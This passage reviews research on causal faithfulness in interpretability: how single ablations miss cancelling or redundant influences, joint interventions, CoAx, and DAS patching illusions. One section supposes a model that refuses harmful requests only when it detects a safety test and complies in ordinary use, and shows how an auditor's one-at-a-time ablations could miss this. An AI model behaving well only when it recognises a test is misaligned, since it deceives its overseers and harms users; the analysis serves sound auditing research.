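The study describes its graph as a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 edges in Kendiukhov's earlier one. The growth comes from ablating more source features. The earlier graph had 120 sources, spread over four layers, although the later study's comparison assigns all 52,116 edges to 30 features in layer 5. The number of edges per source to any given layer hardly changed. Kendiukhov had found that a layer-5 feature had about 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17, and the figures from exhaustive tracing work out at 171 and 63. The new edges start at features that nobody had ablated before, and ablating those features one at a time was enough to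 find them.

A much smaller experiment does bear on hidden influence. Kendiukhov took eight triplets of features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Most triplets had related biological labels. For each triplet, he ablated every combination of features and compared the joint effect on layer-17 features with the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect averaged 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for same-pathway triplets. It exceeded the sum for only 7 of 5,000 responses. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no gates that need several features at once.

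The ratios fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. An OR gate, the kind of redundancy that hides edges, makes the joint effect of ablating both features larger than the sum of their separate effects. An AND gate gives a ratio of one half, because ablating either feature removes the whole response. A chain from layer 0 through layer 5 to layer 11 would also push the ratio below 1.

The ratios may not show an interaction. They compare standardised effects, and the companion study's method divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If the features have equal effects that add and vary independently between cells, ablating two doubles the average but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2. The joint standardised effect is then 0.71 times the sum of the individual ones. For three features the ratio is 0.58. If the later study calculated its effects in the same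 way, its results of 0.74 and 0.59 are close to what such additive features would produce. The same scaling makes it harder to detect a joint effect larger than the sum, so the seven cases are only weak evidence against hidden redundancy.

The companion study also reports that 80.1% of its edges are "inhibitory", ranging from 65% to 89% across four combinations of model, autoencoder and cells. Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory when ablating the source lowers the target, so most of these sources support their targets and about a fifth oppose them. Opposing influences are therefore common enough for cancellation to be possible. But these percentages cover only the signs of total effects that passed the threshold, so they leave out pairs whose paths cancelled.

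The choice of cells strongly affected the number of edges. With the same model and autoencoders, a layer-0 feature had 236 edges to layer 5 on cells from a leukaemia line and 75 on a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

### Checking fast estimates against real ablations

Ablating every connection is slow, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested how accurate such estimates are in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of the real one. The model has 604 types of connection, few enough to ablate one at a time. Dhawan ablated each type in ten trained versions of the model for two behaviours, then compared the results with estimates from EAP, the gradient method that missed both heads in the toy OR circuit.

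An estimate, like an ablation, has to assume a replacement value for the connection. The table shows what happens when the estimate and the ablation use different values. "Average" means the connection's average current on other films. The correlation covers all 604 connections for the main behaviour, and the last column averages over both behaviours.

| Replacement assumed by EAP | Replacement used in ablation | Rank correlation | Top 20 connections that EAP also puts in its top 20 |
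|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| Average | Average | 0.88 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Average | 0.19 | 9.7 |

The mismatch ruins the overall ranking but does less harm at the top. A random top-20 connection still outranked a random other connection 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched estimate. Even the matched estimate would lose edges, since it placed 72 of the 400 top-20 connections across the ten models and two behaviours outside its own top 40. Dhawan had predicted that inhibitory connections would be over-represented among the misses, but they were only slightly so, making up half of the misses and 43–46% of all top-20 connections.

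These misses are approximation errors. Dhawan's reference is single ablation, so a connection whose influence single ablation doesn't reveal counts as unimportant in the reference too. The reference also depends on what replaces the ablated value. On average, only five or six connections were in the top 20 under all three kinds of replacement Dhawan tried.

In another experiment, Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest measured effects and set the rest to zero. It took a median of 320 connections to reproduce the model's response to six of eight test films. This may be because single ablations miss joint effects, but hundreds of small additive effects or the damage done by zeroing half the network could also explain it.

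### Whether the same graph comes back

If an edge appears in one graph of a behaviour but not in another, at least one of the graphs may be missing something. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five language models. Each circuit contained the top 10% of units according to EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. They then calculated what share of a typical circuit's units recurred in at least half of the examples.

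The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. The circuit was therefore nearly the same every time with the larger units, but nearly new every time with single neurons. The high figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the larger units also recur across unrelated tasks. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit.

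The circuit also depended on the choice of estimate. For the same task and with large units, circuits from EAP-IG and another gradient-based method had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Some of the variation between examples is probably real. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks without changing the tasks themselves, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for recalling which object is in which box had a fidelity of 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed and 0.27 when it was about the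 eighth.

Researchers usually average an edge's score over all their examples, so an edge that matters greatly for a tenth of the examples can fall below the threshold for inclusion in the graph. The choice of inputs and threshold causes this omission, so faithfulness need not have failed. The edge's influence is still measurable on the prompts where it matters.

Repeated extractions on the same kind of input are more informative, since the task stays fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated ACDC extractions overlapped by 0.795 on average in their smallest Pythia model and by 0.385 in their largest. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.385 means each lacks about 44% of the other's edges.

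Many edges that appear in only some of a model's graphs still contribute to its accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges ACDC found under all five input conditions, then added those it found under only one. Accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model, and it rose almost as much under the other four conditions as under the one where ACDC had found the added edges. Adding the same number of random edges barely helped. So an edge can be missing from four of the five graphs and still be able to carry the computation, as redundancy would predict. But ACDC tests each edge after deleting others, so these results don't show what share of edges we would miss by ablating each one alone in the *intact* network.

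### Networks with a known graph

Measuring how often a graph misses edges requires knowing the correct graph, and one way to know it is to build the network around a chosen graph. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they swapped components' activations between inputs. If a component belonged to the chosen circuit, they penalised the network unless its output changed as the algorithm's did. If the component was outside the circuit, they penalised any change from the correct output.

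*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the errors of three methods on 16 of these networks. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, uses a penalty that favours few edges.

| Method | Missed edges per network | False edges per network | Share of errors that are missed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
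| EAP | about 2.2 | 0.85 | 72% |

All three methods miss edges more often than they add false ones, so a missing arrow in their graphs is less reliable than an arrow that is present. The shares are calculated by dividing missed edges by all errors rather than by all true edges, so they don't measure how often faithfulness is violated. They also mix threshold effects with approximation errors.

These networks are poorly suited to finding faithfulness failures. Training pushes each circuit component to have the effect that the algorithm gives it, which removes much of the cancellation and redundancy that an ordinary network might contain. It also tests components outside the circuit one at a time, so it could miss two that can substitute for each other. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues replaced activations with zero, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest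 that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they consider zero ablation unreliable.

Ordinary language models have no known graph to compare against, so researchers usually use a circuit that people found by hand. On the IOI task, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that three EAP-family methods got a perfect score on a patching test of the behaviour even though they recovered only 60–67% of the heads in the reference circuit. But Wang and colleagues also used ablations to find the reference circuit, so it may lack some of the same hidden influences.

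### What a direct measurement would take

No published study appears to have directly measured how often faithfulness fails in a language model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare two interventions on the same network. Some find OR edges with denoising that noising misses, and others find heads whose removal is compensated for by later components. These experiments show that ablating one component at a time in real language models can miss real influences, but they cover only a few tasks and don't sample pairs of components at random.

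A partial measurement looks feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers. A researcher could draw pairs at random and measure the earlier head's effect on the later one twice, once with all the components in between held fixed and once with those components free to respond. Among pairs with a substantial direct effect, the share with a total effect below the threshold would estimate how often opposing paths hide a connection. If that share were around 10%, 500 such pairs would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

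The result would probably underestimate the overall violation rate. It would leave out pairs connected only through other components and miss any head whose direct effect is hidden because another head already supplies the same signal.

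## Joint interventions that recover missed edges

Intervening on several variables at once can reveal influences that single interventions miss. In the three-variable model, raising X1 alone doesn't change X3, but raising X1 while holding X2 fixed increases X3 by 0.4, which recovers the missing arrow from X1 to X3.

This works only if the researcher knows to hold X2 fixed. A larger graph may contain hundreds of variables that could be held fixed and no indication of which arrows are missing.

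### Drawing too many arrows and deleting the false ones

Mazaheri and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need such hints. It requires hard interventions and a graph with no omitted common causes. In place of ordinary faithfulness, it assumes intervention-immediacy faithfulness, under which a variable must respond if a single arrow is the only path left to it. The algorithm has four steps:

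1. Intervene on each variable alone, and draw an arrow from it to everything that responds.
2. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow between them.
3. Go through the variables in causal order. For each arrow into a variable, hold fixed enough other variables to block every other path from the arrow's source, then intervene on the source.
4. Delete the arrow if the target doesn't respond.

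In the three-variable model, step 1 finds X1→X2 and X2→X3. Step 2 adds X1→X3, although X3 never responded to X1. Step 3 holds X2 fixed and changes X1. X3 changes by 0.4, so the algorithm keeps X1→X3. If the true graph were a chain, the first two steps would produce the same three arrows, but X3 would not change in step 3 and the algorithm would delete X1→X3.

The first two steps can't lose a true arrow. Cancellation can hide an arrow from A to C only if A also reaches C by a longer path. On at least one such path, the first child must respond to A, because A reaches it only through a direct arrow. The same reasoning applies to each later arrow on the path, so a chain of visible responses always runs from A to C.

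### How many variables to hold at once

The number of variables a researcher must hold fixed depends on how many separate paths the graph contains. For any two variables with no arrow between them, the researcher can block every directed path from one to the other by fixing some set of other variables. The minimum size of that set equals the largest number of these paths that share no intermediate variable. Mazaheri and colleagues use κ for the largest value of this minimum across all such pairs. If A influences C only through four variables, each on its own path, and no other pair needs more, κ is 4.

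The algorithm provably recovers the whole graph if the researcher can intervene on κ + 1 variables at once (the blocking set plus the source). It needs n single interventions, where n is the number of variables, and at most one joint intervention per pair, so the total grows with the square of n. Ten variables need at most 10 + 45 = 55 interventions.

If the researcher can intervene on at most k variables at once, and k is κ or less, some false arrows remain. Mazaheri and colleagues call the resulting graph the k-robust transitive closure. It has an extra arrow between any two variables that take k or more others to separate. Graphs with the same closure form an equivalence class that these experiments can't tell apart. For example, single interventions produce the same three arrows for the plain chain and the full three-variable graph.

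Under the algorithm's assumptions, a limited budget produces false arrows but no missing ones, whereas pruned circuits tend to leave out real arrows. Testing recorded data for conditional independence can remove some of the false arrows, since A and C in a plain chain A → B → C are independent given B. In an extracted graph, however, omitted common causes can make this test unreliable.

The assumption is also much weaker than strong faithfulness. With coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a linear model violates the averages-based version at strength λ only if at least one coefficient is smaller than λ in absolute value. The ten-variable graph in which one variable influences eight others that all influence a last one has 16 arrows, so at λ = 0.01 about 15% of models (1 − 0.99¹⁶) violate the assumption. Strong faithfulness excludes over 99.9% of the same models.

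### Tests on simulated graphs

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 random linear models with ten variables and about 25 arrows each. They counted one error for each arrow they would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. The unrestricted algorithm made about four errors when coefficients were between −1 and 1 and interventions shifted a variable by ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

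Weaker interventions made joint tests less useful. With shifts of one standard deviation, the algorithm did no better than two methods that rely on independence tests. With shifts of five standard deviations, it beat both once it could intervene on two variables at once.

The paper presents a second experiment, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, as a test of path cancellation. With shifts of five standard deviations, the algorithm made about six errors, and the other methods made 15 to 19. But an indirect path of two steps has an effect of at most 0.01 in this experiment, which is too small to offset a typical direct effect of 0.05. The experiment mainly tests whether a method can detect weak arrows, and intervening on more variables at once barely improved the results. The proof is much better evidence that the algorithm can handle cancellation.

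### Blocking every path in a transformer

Taken literally, κ is zero for the computation graph of GPT-2 small, because every attention head connects directly to every head in later layers and no path connects heads in the same layer. The algorithm would return the full graph, which researchers already know from the code.

Researchers want to know which of those connections are strong enough to matter. To isolate the direct effect of a head in layer 0 on a head in layer 11, they have to block every other route by holding fixed the 120 heads and 11 MLP layers in between. If the graph treats MLP neurons as separate nodes, the total rises to almost 34,000.

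A large blocking set is not a serious obstacle in a neural network, because a program can overwrite 131 activations in a single run, whereas a biologist would learn little from a cell with 131 genes knocked out at once. One run can even measure many direct effects. The researcher changes one head, records what each later component computes, and restores that component's stored output before it reaches anything downstream, so the only change each later component receives is the one in the source. For GPT-2 small, 132 such runs per prompt would cover all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

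Changing one component while holding the others fixed recovers direct effects hidden by cancellation, but a redundant cause stays hidden while the other cause is held "on". To find redundant components, researchers have to remove some of them before testing the others.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues do this with a method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set, S, of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit. CoAx then ablates each remaining component u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing S. The score is the growth in the size of its effect:

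score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

CoAx measures size by computing the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its original probability, and then averaging over prompts. A shift that is the same for all tokens doesn't affect the variance, just as it doesn't affect the model's predictions. The method doesn't require the right answer.

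Gong and colleagues prove that certain measurements of the intact network can't substitute for this comparison. In their example, a signal reaches the output multiplied by q + (1 − q)·b, where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but influences nothing.

When q is 1, the multiplier is 1 regardless of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient of the output with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, so any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must be the same for both. When q is 0, the multiplier equals b, so ablating the backup removes the signal, while ablating n still has no effect.

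They also show what the change in a component's effect contains. If the primary set has two members, s and t, the effect of u after their removal is

I(u) + I(u,s) + I(u,t) + I(u,s,t)

I(u) is the effect of ablating u alone. I(u,s) is the effect of ablating u and s together minus their separate effects. I(u,s,t) is the effect of ablating all three minus their separate effects and the pairwise interaction terms. A single comparison of u's effect with S intact and with S ablated gives the sum of all the interaction terms involving u and members of S, however large S is.

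But interactions with opposite signs can still cancel within this sum. The score can also overlook a component whose effect changes direction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, backup head 11.2's contribution to the logit difference went from −0.36 to +0.24. The effect changed sign but shrank in magnitude, so a growth score based on the logit difference would be negative.

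### Recovering the IOI backups

The IOI task shows why removal matters. The table shows how far the logit difference falls from its initial 2.57 when Gong and colleagues ablate different groups of heads.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

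Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Only ablating both groups together shows how much the task depends on them.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how highly the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing would score 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, while the best attribution method applied to the intact network, the gradient method AtP*, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their original effect, scored 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to AtP* raised its score to 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing heads before and after the removal.

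The AUC makes recovery look more complete than it is, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. CoAx ranked four of them in its top eight and six in its top twenty. Some of the misses may be due to how the heads were labeled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so a method that looks for growth in effect should rank them low. However, the two studies used different replacement activations, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

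Other measurements of the intact network did nearly as well as CoAx or better. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name from the end of the sentence scored 0.96. The proof covers only activations, gradients and single ablations, so these results don't contradict it. But the attention ranking requires knowing what a name mover does, and researchers seldom have that kind of knowledge about an unfamiliar circuit.

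The recovery depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, so damaging the network by a similar amount is not enough to expose the backups. The growth wasn't a side effect of normalisation, since freezing the normalisation factors raised the AUC to 0.983.

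### Whether the added heads complete the circuit

A complete circuit should respond as the full network does when components are removed. Gong and colleagues measure incompleteness by removing the name movers from the circuit and the full network, then comparing how much the logit difference falls in each. The circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50.

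A lower incompleteness score doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads by effect after removal alone lowered incompleteness to 0.18, although only one of the top eight was a known backup. Wang and colleagues' full circuit, which includes all eight known backups, scored higher, at 0.30.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with each method's chosen heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. With CoAx's heads, the logit difference was off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, though they describe CoAx as a close match. CoAx did better on the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

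Gong and colleagues got more direct evidence by stopping the chosen heads from responding. After removing the name movers, they held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. CoAx had therefore found heads that contribute to the repair, whether or not earlier researchers had labelled them as backups.

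They repeated this kind of test one head at a time in GPT-2 small, using four types of primary set and three forms of prompt for each. Growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Outside the name-mover example, then, CoAx only weakly predicts how much repair an individual head performs.

### Eight other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models. They gave each model random sequences of tokens that repeat once, and took its four strongest induction heads as the primary set. They then used each method to choose ten more heads. The table shows the drop in the log-probability of the repeated tokens when all 14 heads were removed, divided by the drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

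| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 |
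| Same average without Qwen | 3.55 | 4.41 | 3.76 |

CoAx beat random selection of heads in every model, and it beat each of the other two methods in five of the eight. But AtP* had a slightly higher average, and with Qwen excluded, ordinary single ablation did best. A method can also score well on this test by choosing any heads whose ablation harms task performance, including heads that already mattered in the intact network. The results therefore show that CoAx finds important heads in other models, but they are weak evidence that those heads are backups.

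### The cost of joint interventions

CoAx takes little compute because it removes only one primary set. Scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. However, the researcher must already know half of the redundant mechanism. Supplying one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set reduced the AUC to 0.74.

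Much of the signal can also remain if an intervention misses some of the primary components. In the true-or-false task of Ahmad and colleagues, some models had two core neurons. Small changes to both together moved later directions more than the two separate changes did in total, because when only one neuron was changed, the other still carried part of the signal. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The net backup response grew as they removed more heads, and copy suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. The apparent repair mechanism therefore depends on how many heads the researchers remove.

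The primary set can be a circuit that an earlier search found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used this approach to test for backup circuits, but scored the remaining edges only after deleting the first circuit. On the IOI task, gradients measured only after removing the name movers recovered the backups less well than a comparison of the states before and after the removal.

Without a primary set, the number of combinations grows rapidly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Feature graphs have far more combinations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that ablating 4,065 features one at a time took 17.7 hours, or about 16 seconds each. At that speed, ablating every pair would take about four years, and ablating every group of three would take more than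 5,000 years.

Ablating components only one at a time can miss large effects. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse and sort sequences. Some early components had high gradient scores but seemed unimportant when Ye ablated them individually. Ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to search the combinations more selectively by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components that a circuit can't leave out entirely without losing its guarantee. A pair of interchangeable components would form a blocking set of two. The search stops at sets of three, so it would miss a group of four components if any one of them were enough. Even with this limit, it was the slowest of the three procedures the paper compares.

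*ProxySPEX* (2025) instead learns a sparse set of interactions between attention heads. On a set of US history questions, it chose better heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B than LASSO, a standard sparse linear fit, did. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the learned effects in deeper layers than in earlier ones. But a sparse method can miss redundancy spread thinly over many components.

Removing more components also takes a network further from its normal activations, so the results are harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their values on a corrupted prompt, and the logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit's outputs were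 replaced, so their effect after the replacement was a poor guide to their normal role.

Partial removal can reduce this problem. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the size of the backups' outputs rose by about 4, 8, 11 and 15%. Because even the smallest reduction produced a measurable response, researchers could look for backups with much smaller interventions, although they would still miss a backup that switches on only after a large loss.

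## Which interpretability claims survive

Researchers can't jointly intervene on every combination of components, so they will probably miss some influences. How much this matters depends on what they claim. The table lists seven common claims and the assumptions each one requires beyond the experiment.

| Claim | What it assumes | Needs faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| This intervention changed that output | The change was not due to chance | No |
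| This component is sufficient for the behaviour | The rest of the run is typical of the cases the claim covers | No |
| This component is necessary for the behaviour | The ablation did no other damage | No |
| This component has no influence | Any influence would have shown up in the test | Yes |
| The graph is complete | No arrows or common causes are missing | Yes |
| This graph is the only one that fits | The evidence rules out every other graph | Yes, and more |
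| The graph predicts the effects of new interventions | The new interventions resemble the ones already tested | No |

If zeroing a head lowers the logit difference by 1, that observation remains true whatever hidden paths the network contains. Claims of sufficiency and necessity also rest on observed effects. A component is sufficient in a corrupted run if restoring it brings the behaviour back, and necessary under a given ablation if the behaviour disappears without it.

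Even the claim that a component is *not* necessary survives, but it does not imply that the network doesn't use the component. One input to an OR gate, for example, can influence the output without being necessary.

Anyone who claims that a causal graph is complete is also claiming that there is no direct influence wherever an arrow is missing, and assuming that no omitted variable acts on several of the graph's nodes. Claiming that the graph is the only one that fits the results requires still more evidence, because intervening on one node at a time can fail to distinguish a chain from the same chain with an extra arrow, even when faithfulness holds.

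### An auditor's null result

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model behaves well only because it recognises safety tests. The auditor gives it 500 harmful requests in the style of a test, and it refuses them all. An autoencoder feature that seems to mean "this is a test" is active on every request. When the auditor sets this feature to zero and repeats the requests, the model still refuses every one. The auditor concludes that the model doesn't use its recognition of tests, so it should refuse just as reliably in ordinary use.

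The experiment supports a much narrower claim. If the requests are a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that zeroing the feature would change fewer than 0.6% of refusals on similar requests. A larger sample would tighten that bound, but it wouldn't show that recognising tests has no effect on refusals.

A model might refuse a request whenever a score is above zero. The score starts at −3, and three features that detect tests add 2 each, so it reaches 3 on a test. Zeroing any one of them lowers the score to 1, and the model still refuses. An auditor who zeroes the features one at a time could measure every effect correctly and still wrongly conclude that the refusal doesn't depend on detecting a test. In ordinary use all three features are off, the score is −3, and the model complies.

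In this case, recording the score instead of counting refusals would have revealed the problem. The score wouldn't reveal it if a later component made up the lost 2 points, or if the feature acted along opposing paths. For example, recognising a test might make a model more cautious because someone is watching, and less cautious because no real person will be harmed. If these effects cancel on the auditor's requests, zeroing the feature doesn't change the score, but they may not cancel on other requests.

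Lin and Liu (2026) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that an ablation may have no effect because the network spreads the information over many units.

The auditor could simultaneously ablate all the features that respond to tests, or switch them on for ordinary requests. If either experiment changes the refusals, the auditor can reject the original conclusion without assuming faithfulness. If neither does, the conclusion becomes more plausible but still depends on the auditor having found every relevant feature.

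### Effects that appear only in unnatural states

Arrows that do appear in the graph can also be misleading. An intervention may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the output may then change because of a path that ordinary inputs never use. The effect is real, but it isn't evidence of how the network normally works.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second would affect the output if it varied but is always zero.

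Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole unit, which means replacing only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. For example, we can patch the diagonal direction, which mixes the first two units equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit, which normally carries the signal, would have given the same output, but the diagonal patch produces it by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

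Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers in the IOI task. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They searched the layer-8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and the residual stream after it. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

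| What the researchers patched | Share of the lead removed | Predictions that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

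Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increases the correct name's lead, but patching one direction inside the layer removes nearly half of that lead. Most of this effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the corresponding part is removed, so it is a much better candidate for the real signal.

This kind of error is closely related to path cancellation. In the three-unit network, the two diagonals of the first two units contribute x and −x to the output, so the patch can also be described as disturbing one of two paths that normally cancel, instead of opening an unused one. The two descriptions use different variables for the same activations, and there is no reason to prefer either in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the cancellation reading but find it implausible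 for real models, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and they regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They show that removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore would also discredit the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the real carrier. Patching that unit's value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after that part is removed. They also consider the IOI evidence weak because only 4.2% of predictions changed, whereas they saw accuracies of around 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca.

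The criticism of the test is sound. The low number of changed predictions is less of a problem. Several components usually share a signal, so a patch that removes half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the prediction. The best evidence from Makelov and colleagues is the contrast with patching the whole layer, and that contrast doesn't depend on the disputed test.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, all produce activations outside the network's usual distribution. Geometry makes this hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its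 centre.

Such a state is often harmless, for instance when later weights ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also construct a classifier in which it isn't. One of its units computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and stays off unless the result is positive, which never happens for natural examples of either class. A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an example of class B. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which switches the unit on at 0.5. The classifier now outputs A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that no natural example of A activates.

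In an ordinary network, nobody knows which effects of an intervention come from pathways that are normally silent. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes when those pathways worked through unusual activity in individual neurons. DAS searches for whatever changes the output, and the planted pathways were often easier to use than the model's own.

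Checking whether the patched activation looked natural didn't help. On the same task, two measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying successes that used a planted pathway, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning the model with every later neuron confined to its range on normal inputs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This gave an AUC of at least 0.82 when individual neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

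By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in unmodified models relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement appeared to rely on such activity. These results suggest that the problem is rare in ordinary patching, but the test would miss most pathways that combine normal values in unusual ways, since it caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways of this kind.

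### Testing a stated hypothesis

Causal abstraction, whose theory Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in 2025, starts from a proposed explanation instead of extracting one. The researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network might do the task, and specifies which activations correspond to each of its variables. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the test, called an interchange intervention:

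1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the small model on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the corresponding activations with those from the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The share of tests in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Testing a hypothesis that predicts the result of every test doesn't require assuming faithfulness, because a null result can count against the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher proposes the chain X1→X2→X3 for the three-variable model, with the correct strengths of 0.8 and −0.5. The chain predicts that raising X1 by 1 lowers X3 by 0.4. X3 doesn't change, so the researcher rejects the chain. Someone who drew an arrow for each observed response would have accepted it, because changing X1 changes X2 and changing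 X2 changes X3.

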